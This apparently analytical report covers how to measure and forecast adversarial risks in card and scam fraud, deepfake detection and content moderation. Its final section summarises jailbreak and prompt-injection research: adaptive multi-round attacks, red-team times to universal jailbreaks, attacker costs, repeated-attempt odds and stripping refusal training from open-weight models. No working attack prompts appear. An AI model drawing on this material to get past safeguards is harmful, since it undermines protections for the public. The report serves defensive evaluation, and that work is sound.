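| Year | Card losses (£ million) | Share of card spending | Implied spending (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 504 | 0.141% | 360 |
| 2008 | 610 | 0.12% | 510 |
| 2010 | 365 | 0.074% | 490 |
| 2017 | 565 | 0.070% | 810 |
| 2021 | 525 | 0.063% | 830 |
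| 2025 | 595 | 0.057% | 1,040 |

Losses in 2025 were 18% higher than in 2004, while spending almost tripled. Prices rose by much more than 18% in that time, so losses fell in real terms. Progress was uneven, and the rate climbed back to 0.084% in 2015. (The table leaves out 2018 and 2019 because UK Finance's rates for those years imply that card spending fell by almost a quarter in one year. The entries have probably slipped by a year.)

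This series excludes authorised scams, which now cost nearly as much as card fraud. UK Finance has comparable figures for them only from 2020. Total losses, including scams, rose from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025.

In the EEA, total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while the rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments. The rate could have risen by a fifth without changing this rounded figure. It is far lower than the British rate, mainly because it includes very large bank transfers between companies. For cards alone, the payments news site The Paypers gave a European rate of 0.031% for the first half of 2023.

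Other countries have done worse than Britain. King found that the fraud rate on Australian cards almost doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 0.038% to 0.075%. The rate on American debit cards from large banks rose from 0.078% in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*.

In *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), Anderson, Barton and colleagues repeated a 2012 study and found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of payments. In their view, the payment system had simply become bigger and slightly more efficient. Payment fraud and similar crimes still cost a typical citizen tens of dollars a year, as did defending against cybercrime.

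That result agrees with the British figures for about the same period, when losses rose by 55% but fell from 0.074% to 0.070% of spending. A constant share of spending would have been a good first forecast of losses for British cards in 2010 but a bad one for American debit cards. It would also have missed the growth in scams everywhere.

### Who bears the losses

The American figures also show who paid. These are losses for every $10,000 spent on the debit cards of large banks:

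| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that issued the cards | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Total fraud losses more than doubled, but a bank that looked only at its own losses would conclude that it had held fraud steady. Merchants' losses rose largely because people shopped more online, where the merchant is usually liable. Hayashi could not explain why cardholders' losses also rose. The law protecting cardholders did not change between 2011 and 2021, but banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers may have become slower to report fraud.

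In Britain, by contrast, victims of authorised scams have recovered more of their money. Banks returned 42% of these losses in 2020 and 61% in 2025, so victims' losses after refunds fell from £246 million to £222 million even as criminals took more. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims for domestic transfers of up to £85,000.

The new reimbursement rule may also have changed criminals' behaviour. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it, recorded a fall in the types of fraud the rule covers. UK Finance's wider count, which includes international transfers and larger businesses, rose by 19% in 2025. Criminals may have moved to payments outside the rule, but the two counts differ in too many ways to prove this. Reimbursement can also raise the recorded total, because victims have more reason to report a scam when they expect a refund.

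Revisions can remove an apparent success. When the 2024 figures first came out, Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reported a 20% fall in the number of authorised scams, which UK Finance attributed to better detection technology and more aware customers. UK Finance later revised the fall to less than half a percent and raised total losses for the year from £1.17 billion to £1.23 billion.

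### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

In May 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, which it gave as growth of 32% a year. Its forecasters scored each of the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's annual report for how much generative AI would increase the risk. They then used past trends and the judgement of Deloitte's specialists to assign growth rates to each type under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about AI adoption.

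None of the three scenarios specifies what defenders will do. Deloitte urged banks to invest more in fraud prevention, but its published method does not estimate how much that would reduce losses. Past trends reflect past improvements in defence, so the forecast implicitly assumes that defenders keep improving at roughly their old pace while criminals speed up.

Total losses were on course after one year. Growth of 32% implies $16.2 billion in 2024, and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion. But losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use email to obtain unauthorised transfers, grew more slowly than in Deloitte's aggressive scenario. Deloitte thought that AI could raise them from $2.7 billion in 2022 to $11.5 billion in 2027. Steady growth would have brought them to about $4.8 billion in 2024, but the FBI recorded $2.8 billion. In Britain, losses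 from the closest equivalents fell in 2025, to their lowest since 2020 for invoice scams and since 2021 for impersonation of chief executives.

The FBI's total therefore grew for reasons other than the one Deloitte emphasised. It also depends on how many victims complain, and it can't show how much of the fraud involved AI. A forecast of AI-enabled fraud needs a count of frauds in which criminals used AI and an estimate of how many would have succeeded without it.

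A later Deloitte forecast includes defenders, but only in an alternative scenario. Using Federal Trade Commission data, Deloitte estimates that authorised scams will cost Americans $14.9 billion in 2028, up from $8.3 billion in 2024. If AI-driven fraud outpaces defences, the 2028 estimate rises to $18.2 billion. The baseline growth is about 16% a year, half the rate in the earlier forecast, although the two forecasts cover different kinds of fraud. Deloitte expects most of the increase to come from investment scams, which British banks have also found hard to stop. American banks have less financial reason than British banks to stop these scams, because US law does not generally require them to reimburse victims.

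## Content moderation: what can be judged from the content itself

Banks struggle to stop investment scams because nothing in a payment shows whether the investment exists. Social media companies have a similar problem when they decide which posts break their rules. A moderator can tell from a picture whether it shows a naked person, but often can't tell whether the scene really happened.

### When a better classifier helps the forger

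Cunningham separates holes that defenders can plug from holes they can only watch, and draws a related distinction for items that one side produces and the other inspects. Sometimes the forbidden property is in the item itself, as with nudity. A perfect classifier then favours the defender, because the only pictures that get past it are ones the rules allow. Other properties depend on outside facts, such as whether a photograph records a real event. A forger with the same classifier as the platform can then revise each draft until it passes, so a better classifier also helps the forger make better fakes.

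A little mathematics shows how far apart the two cases can end up. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes that a detector catches and the share of genuine photographs that it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. With only the picture to go on, the best score any detector can reach is

balanced accuracy = (1 + T)/2

where T is the largest difference that any test could achieve between the share of fakes it flags and the share of photographs it flags. If every fake has some feature that no photograph has, T is 1 and perfect detection is possible. If fakes look exactly like photographs, T is 0 and the best detector can only guess.

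Apart from borderline cases, T is 1 for nudity, and better image generators don't change that. But forgers can lower T for fakes by making them look more like photographs. Suppose a nudity filter and a fake detector have identical records and both score 80% today, and T for fakes is 0.8, which limits the fake detector to 90%. AI then improves until both are within one point of their limits, but better generators have also reduced T for fakes to 0.2, which lowers the fake detector's limit to 60%. The nudity filter now scores 99% and the fake detector 59%. A forecaster who extrapolated from their past scores would have predicted the same rise for both.

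The forger's advantage depends on having a copy of the detector. If the detector catches 90% of drafts, and each draft is an independent try, a forger with a copy needs ten drafts on average to find one that passes. If it catches 99%, the forger needs 100 on average, which may still cost very little if AI makes drafts almost free. A forger without a copy has to test drafts on the platform itself, as spammers do with filters.

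Many rules depend both on what the content shows and on facts outside it. Anyone can see that a picture is sexual, but not whether the person in it consented. The same video of an attack can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another. Kayyali (2025) reports in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that the Syrian Archive, which preserves such evidence, helped restore over 650,000 items that platforms had taken down.

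### What automated moderation does well

In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with free expression and privacy, discussed AI moderation with its members. Its summary, *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), reports that AI tools do relatively well at detecting nudity, which they can judge from the image, and far worse on misinformation and identity verification. The summary gives no error rates, so this is only informed opinion, but it fits Cunningham's distinction.

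Language models have also made it easier to enforce rules about what a post contains. The Integrity Institute's *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier* gives the example of a social network that bans incitement to violence. Building a traditional classifier for that rule would probably take thousands of labelled examples, while adapting a language model might take a handful. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models for a fall in the share of Facebook views that were of nudity or sexual activity, from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

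How well a defender can judge an item depends on what the defender already knows as well as on the item itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that, in a test, new language models were better than both Meta's existing automation and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, though Meta published no figures. This seems to contradict the Global Network Initiative on identity, but a celebrity's face, name and real accounts are public knowledge, so a model can compare the impostor with facts it already has. The model has much less to go on when a scammer poses as somebody's cousin.

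### Detectors in the laboratory and in the wild

Deepfakes are pictures, video or audio made or altered with AI, usually to show a person doing or saying something they didn't. Researchers have compared how well detectors do on standard test sets and on fakes that people actually shared.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains material that social media users and journalists flagged as possibly fake during 2024. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images, mostly from news and fact-checking sites and social media, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table shows average scores for each group of detectors.

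| Detectors | Material from the wild | Measure | Score on earlier tests | Score in the wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for video | 45 hours | AUC | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3 for audio | 56.5 hours | AUC | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 3 for images | 1,975 images | AUC | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 10 image classifiers | 1,238 images | Balanced accuracy | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| 6 language models specialised in forgeries | 1,238 images | Balanced accuracy | 75.6% | 60.4% |

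(The first three rows come from Chandra and colleagues and the last two from Yu and colleagues.)

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5, so a fall from 0.97 to 0.54 removes more than nine tenths of the detector's advantage over guessing. Commercial detectors did better. The best ones that Chandra and colleagues tested correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio and 82% of images. They estimate that a human analyst would be right at least 90% of the time, based on how often trained people agreed when labelling the material.

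These drops do not prove that fakes have become indistinguishable from photographs. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest, the average AUC rose to 0.90 for audio and 0.70 for video, but only to 0.62 for images. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) then showed in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that one of the image detectors had mainly needed better training settings, which raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%. The fakes of 2024 evidently still differed from genuine material in ways that a detector could learn. (The audio result is probably flattering, because the team sometimes relied on commercial detectors to help decide which clips were fake.)

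Much of the drop therefore came from unfamiliar material. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found that detectors from government programmes did worse than academic ones trained on fakes from a wider range of generators, and that detectors only a few years old seemed largely obsolete. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made over 500,000 deepfake images to mimic real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. Ordinary image processing, such as compression or enhancement, could make the results considerably worse.

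Some of the drop also reflects how researchers chose the material. People often sent items to Chandra's team because they couldn't tell whether the items were real, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of deepfakes. No forger in these studies revised the fakes against the detectors being tested. The results show that detectors trained on old fakes do badly on new ones, but a nudity filter might also do badly on a new kind of picture. To test Cunningham's distinction properly, researchers would have to put a nudity filter and a fake detector through the same comparison for several years, with an adaptive attacker working against each.

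### What the picture leaves out

Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that outside facts matter. They also tested eight general-purpose AI models, which averaged 73.1% balanced accuracy, well above the specialised detectors. These models can use information about events as well as the image itself. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire in question. A GPT model accepted the same picture because the light and terrain looked right.

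For 126 of the fakes, the researchers compared the original post with a version cropped to the picture alone. Cropping raised the image classifiers' detection rate by 5 percentage points but lowered the general-purpose models' rate by 13 points. The general-purpose models' rate fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign that AI had made the image, such as a watermark, and text describing the supposed event. On the 35 posts where cropping removed neither, their rate stayed about the same.

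Small edits to real photographs were the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of these, most detectors accepted both versions as real. One edit removed two parked vehicles from a photograph submitted as proof that someone had cleared a fire hazard, and none of the 24 detectors told the two versions apart. Almost everything in such a picture is genuine, and an empty parking space is not unusual.

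The training data for some of the general-purpose models may have included these fakes, or articles exposing them, which would have given those models an unfair advantage. If so, they would do worse on fakes made after their training.

As with payment fraud, even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms in use. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If 1 in 100 images on a platform were fake, Gemini would flag about 60 fakes and 155 genuine photographs in every 10,000 images. This problem is easy to miss in tests with a high proportion of fakes. *VendorBench-100*, by Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), contains 79 fakes and 21 genuine images, so a detector that labelled every image fake would be 79% accurate.

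### Why removals are a poor forecasting target

Platforms publish far more data about what they remove than researchers can collect, which makes removals a tempting thing to forecast. But the number removed can rise because people break the rules more often, because detection improves or because the rules become stricter. In this example, all three changes raise removals by 10%:

| Situation | Violating posts | Share removed | Posts removed | Violations of the old rules left up |
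|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 80% | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| More violations | 1,100,000 | 80% | 880,000 | 220,000 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 88% | 880,000 | 120,000 |
| Stricter rules, covering 100,000 more posts | 1,100,000 | 80% | 880,000 | 200,000 |

Platforms also report the proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before a user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021). Yet leaked documents showed that Facebook's own researchers thought the company dealt with only 3–5% of hate speech, as Engadget reported in *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. Both figures could be right. If users post 100,000 hateful messages and the company removes 5,000, of which it found 4,850 itself,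 the proactive rate is 97%, but 95% of the hate speech remains. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting content.

Facebook disputed the criticism and pointed to prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content. The company estimates it by having a sample of views labelled. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) explains that a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Prevalence therefore includes content that the company missed, wrongly cleared or removed too late.

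Prevalence is much closer to effective performance than the number of removals is, but views don't measure harm. A threat that only its victim reads counts as one view. Prevalence also includes only what the people or models labelling the sample can recognise. If they mistake a fake for a real photograph, the estimate misses it, as the filter did.

Using AI to label the sample could make this worse. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. Those later reports included the fall in nudity that Meta credits to language models. If similar models remove the content and label the sample, they will often miss the same pictures, and prevalence will look lower than it is. Comparing the AI's labels with those of careful human reviewers would show how large this error is. *Measuring the Prevalence of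 Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system with an optional correction for labelling errors.

### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta's filters would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and act on most others only after a user complained. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged the trade-off, saying Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

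Suppose a platform raises the confidence threshold at which its filter removes posts, without changing the classifier. At the old threshold, the filter removes 1,000 posts, of which 850 break the rules. At the new one, it removes 500, of which 480 break the rules. Wrongful removals fall from 150 to 20, and precision, the share of removals that are correct, rises from 85% to 96%. But the platform now leaves up 370 violating posts that it used to remove.

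The first figures after the change appeared in Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025):

| Facebook | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removals | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
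| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% |

Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts, the fewest since 2018, after rewriting its rules to allow some posts that it used to prohibit. It said that mistaken removals in the United States had halved. Because removals depend on a platform's rules as well as its AI, the halving of Meta's spam removals in three months does not show that its spam filters got worse.

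Prevalence stayed about the same for most other kinds of content. The posts that Meta stopped removing may have had few viewers, or users may have reported them quickly. One quarter is also a short time for people who profit from breaking the rules to notice weaker enforcement and exploit it. Social Media Today pointed out that proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters and inferred that users were seeing more bullying. That may be true, but proactive detection was bound to fall once Meta decided to wait for complaints.

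Anyone fitting a trend to these figures should treat January 2025 as a break and fit the periods before and after it separately. Even that would not be enough for violent and graphic content on Facebook, whose prevalence Meta has explained differently almost every time it changed:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Last of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
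| Third of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample |
| Last of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence tripled in 18 months, but detection was the main cause of only one change, the fall. Forecasting the next figure would require predicting wars and staff training as well as AI.

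### Defences that don't depend on appearance

If a platform can't tell from a picture whether it is genuine, it can look for other evidence, such as the file's provenance, a record of where it came from. Deshmukh and colleagues describe two methods. Content Credentials, a standard backed by a coalition of companies, attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in an image as the generator creates it.

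A signature lets a computer check a fact that can't be judged from the content itself. Better image generators don't help forgers fake signatures, so defenders again have the advantage with signed files. But signatures and watermarks both depend on voluntary adoption, and forgers can choose a generator that adds no watermark. Poynter, a journalism organisation, notes that people can also remove invisible watermarks.

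A file with no provenance record is harder to judge. Suppose that 1 in 100 images is fake and that no fake has a valid signature from a camera. If 5% of genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned image still has only about a 1% chance of being fake, so the missing signature is almost useless as evidence. If 95% of genuine photographs are signed, the chance rises to 17%. A forecast of how well provenance will work therefore depends mostly on how many camera makers, editing programs and platforms will adopt it.

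Even with universal adoption, forgers could sign a photograph of a staged scene, or put the wrong date on a genuine picture to support a false story without any AI. Labels also may not change what viewers believe. In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) note that when a moderator can't control how people act on what they see, only removing information is sure to change the outcome.

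For text, which is harder to watermark, the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* proposes searching the internet for exact matches. A match can show where a passage appeared before, but newly written text will not have one.

Sometimes witnesses provide the evidence that a photograph is real. When Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated, few believed him, because many people had seen the crowd. The Prindle Institute, which writes about ethics, observes that nothing in the picture ruled out AI. Witnesses can't help with an event that only one person filmed, and people may then dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a harm that counts of undetected deepfakes leave out.

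Platforms can also judge the account instead of the post. UT Austin's *Elections in the Age of AI* describes a tool that identifies automated accounts from signs such as how often they post. In 2025 Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. It also broke up a Pakistani network that made realistic propaganda videos with AI. Links between accounts can expose such a network even when its videos are convincing.

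Attackers can respond by posting less often or by using accounts that belong to real people. Meta has already found Russian operations that used freelance social media managers who did not know whom they were working for.

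## Jailbreak defence: fixed tests, expert effort and repeated attempts

AI companies have to stop their models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. They train the models to refuse such requests, and some add separate classifiers that check each question and answer. People who want that help look for jailbreaks and can try again whenever one fails.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

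In 2025, researchers at several AI laboratories attacked 12 published defences and found most far weaker against adaptive attackers than first reported. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing how the defender responds. In each of its 21 scenarios, one AI model does a task such as sorting customer requests or scoring a supplier. Another model controls part of what the first one reads and tries to make it break a rule. A program then checks for a specific violation, such as a secret code appearing in a reply. Most scenarios involve prompt injection or leaks of private data rather than requests for dangerous knowledge, but attackers can adapt in the same way in both settings.

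Three models played both attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker had a memory of earlier rounds but the defender did not, as when a user opens a new conversation with a chatbot.

| Defender | Attacks that succeed in the first round | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

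The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would have produced higher figures.

Some of the increase comes from trying more often. At 1% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. To separate learning from repetition, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts. It lost all 36 contests, while an attacker with a memory and the same number of attempts won 13.

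Memory also helps defenders. In a similar comparison, attackers succeeded 57% of the time against a defender that started afresh each round, but only 31% of the time against one that remembered the earlier rounds. A company that can link one user's conversations might get some of this benefit, unless the attacker switches accounts.

The researchers also turned their adaptive test into a fixed one by replaying the attacks from 62 successful contests. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, but in only 12% against the other two. A developer who tests a new model on attacks collected from an old one may therefore conclude that the new model is much safer, when the attacks are merely out of date.

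The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus to reveal a password in 30 of 60 contests, against 3 of 60 for Gemini. On a task about accepting scientific papers, they succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini and none against Opus. An attacker who can choose the task will pick one the model defends poorly, so Opus's average of 7.9% is a poor guide to the risk for a company that trusts it with passwords. Fixes can be just as uneven. Adding one paragraph to the defender's instructions reduced the rate of successful attacks across six scenarios from 41% to 26%, but it eliminated them on two scenarios and made no difference to the password task.

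### Why progress is getting harder to measure

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field can hardly measure the problems it now studies, whereas it could at least measure the earlier ones it failed to solve. Unlike the adversarial image test, jailbreak research sets no limit on what the attacker may change and has no formal definition of a successful attack.

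Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless. Some attacks may also fool the judge. If a defence uses the same judge to filter its answers, it will get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge misses some harmful answers.

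The measured attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the defence. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) had two automated judges label the same answers. The first labelled 4.4% of them unsafe and the second 0.3%. People who checked a sample without knowing the judges' labels agreed with 14% of the first judge's unsafe labels and 79% of the second's. If a developer switched from the first judge to the second between two model releases, the measured attack success rate would fall by more than 90% even if the model had not changed.

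Finding the worst case has also become harder. Automated search that finds damaging changes to images works badly for text, and Rando and colleagues observed in early 2025 that people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A defence could therefore pass an automated test but fail against a skilled person. Companies also patch their models when somebody reports a jailbreak, often without announcing it. This protects users, but nobody can then repeat an earlier test on the same system. Researchers must also check that a defence leaves the model useful across an open-ended range of tasks.

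These arguments apply more to comparing attack success rates from different papers than to measurement itself. Jain and colleagues avoid having to define harm by checking for specific violations, though this limits them to rules that a program can check. Another approach is to fix what counts as success and measure how much work an attacker needs to achieve it.

### Expert time as a unit

At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a red team of specialists poses as attackers and records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, counted a jailbreak only if it reliably extracted forbidden answers and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

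The red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so an attack success rate would have shown no progress. The time the team needed, however, varied widely. For two leading models released six months apart, the time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. The team broke the first model with a method that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of defence, including new safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

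Expert time is a closer measure of effective performance than a score on a fixed test, because it captures part of what an attack requires. It also has no upper limit, so it can keep rising while the attack success rate stays at 0% or 100%. But it has several weaknesses.

How long a single search takes depends partly on luck. If two systems are equally hard to break and the experts are as likely to succeed in one minute as in any other, one search will take at least twice as long as the other two times in three, and at least 40 times as long about one time in 20. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 40-fold rise, especially as the second model required a new method. But a twofold difference between two systems would be very weak evidence that one was harder to break unless several teams had attacked each one.

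The amount of work in an expert hour also changes, because better tools let an expert test more ideas in that time. The red team already automates part of its search, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The time needed to find a jailbreak could therefore fall even if the defence stayed the same. Comparing results from different years would require attacking an old system again with new tools, which is possible only if the developer has kept that system.

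Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the company blocks it, so later attackers need much less time than the person who discovered it. If 100 people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search time averages about four minutes per person. How quickly a company finds and blocks shared jailbreaks may therefore matter as much as how long the first discovery took. On the other hand, AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to find a similar jailbreak. It also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the answer.

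### Why the 40-fold rise may not carry over

The two models show how much a well-funded defence can improve in one area, but not how fast safeguards in general are improving. Davies (2025), the red team's leader, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the same model could take 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

| System | Forbidden help | Expert time to break it |
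|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's comparison | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, tested in 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

Companies have good reasons to defend some subjects better than others. A classifier built to recognise questions about biological weapons won't catch questions about fraud. Few people have an innocent reason to ask about such weapons, so a company can block these questions strictly without annoying many customers. Blocking questions about computer security as strictly would cause more false positives, because a programmer repairing a flaw may ask the same thing as somebody who wants to exploit it.

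Jailbreak defences also depend on whether a model's weights are public. Anyone can download an open-weight model, cheaply remove its training to refuse, and run it on their own computers without any separate classifier. The developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted human attackers in a public competition. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. A forecaster would therefore learn little about safeguards by extending the capability trend, and would do better to ask which companies will put effort into them and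 for which kinds of request.

Extending the 40-fold rise would also have been a mistake. Another 40-fold rise would have brought the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, within six months. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Since this test concerned cyberattacks, it doesn't show that biological safeguards stopped improving. Six hours could even be a large improvement if GPT-5.5's predecessors took about 10 minutes to break, like the cases in Davies's talk.

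The best comparison between companies is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, which tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

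The $14,000 is a lower bound, because the search had spent that much without succeeding. A larger budget might have broken these two systems as well, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's record of breaking every system. The sum would deter many individuals, but it is small for an organised criminal group.

An attacker who needs a capable model but doesn't care which will choose one that can be jailbroken for $300. This is displacement, as when thieves responded to chip cards by moving to countries that still used magnetic stripes. The strong safeguards on the other two models then protect the public only to the extent that those models can do things the weaker ones can't. AISI similarly notes that cheaper, less protected systems eventually match any given capability, so safeguards on the best models delay misuse instead of preventing it. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare.

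### How risk grows with attempts

Even without a universal jailbreak, an attacker may succeed through persistence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 999 times may answer it the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, a request fails safe 99.9% of the time, but 1,000 attempts succeed 63% of the time.

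This calculation needs the risk of each request, and the average can be misleading. If a tenth of requests carry a 1% risk per attempt and the rest carry none, the average risk is still 0.1%.

| Attempts at each request | Requests that succeed if all carry a 0.1% risk | Requests that succeed if a tenth carry a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
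| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

A test with ten attempts per request could not distinguish these two models, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would get six times as many answers from the first. Forecasting the effect of repeated attempts therefore requires knowing how risk varies between requests.

The difference matters less to a company that wants no harmful answers at all. If 1,000 people each make one randomly chosen request, all different, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% for both models. But the average may depend on a few very risky requests that a small test is likely to miss.

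Companies can also limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success has about a 2% chance per account and needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. This makes attacks more expensive without making the model itself more robust.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. They first estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it is harmful. This is much more informative than a list of refusals, because a request that the model has refused every time may have a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

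The method uses only the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly what the riskiest of 1,000 requests would have. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C/nᵏ

where C and k are constants. On suitable scales this is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it.

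For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. These are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so making the sample ten times as large halves the exponent. If that continues, the forecast is:

| One request in | Has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
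| 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

No request in the test worked more than about 1% of the time, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 requests will include one that works about a third of the time.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts missed by a factor of 50 on average, but when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of a line to the riskiest ones, missed by a factor of 250 on average.

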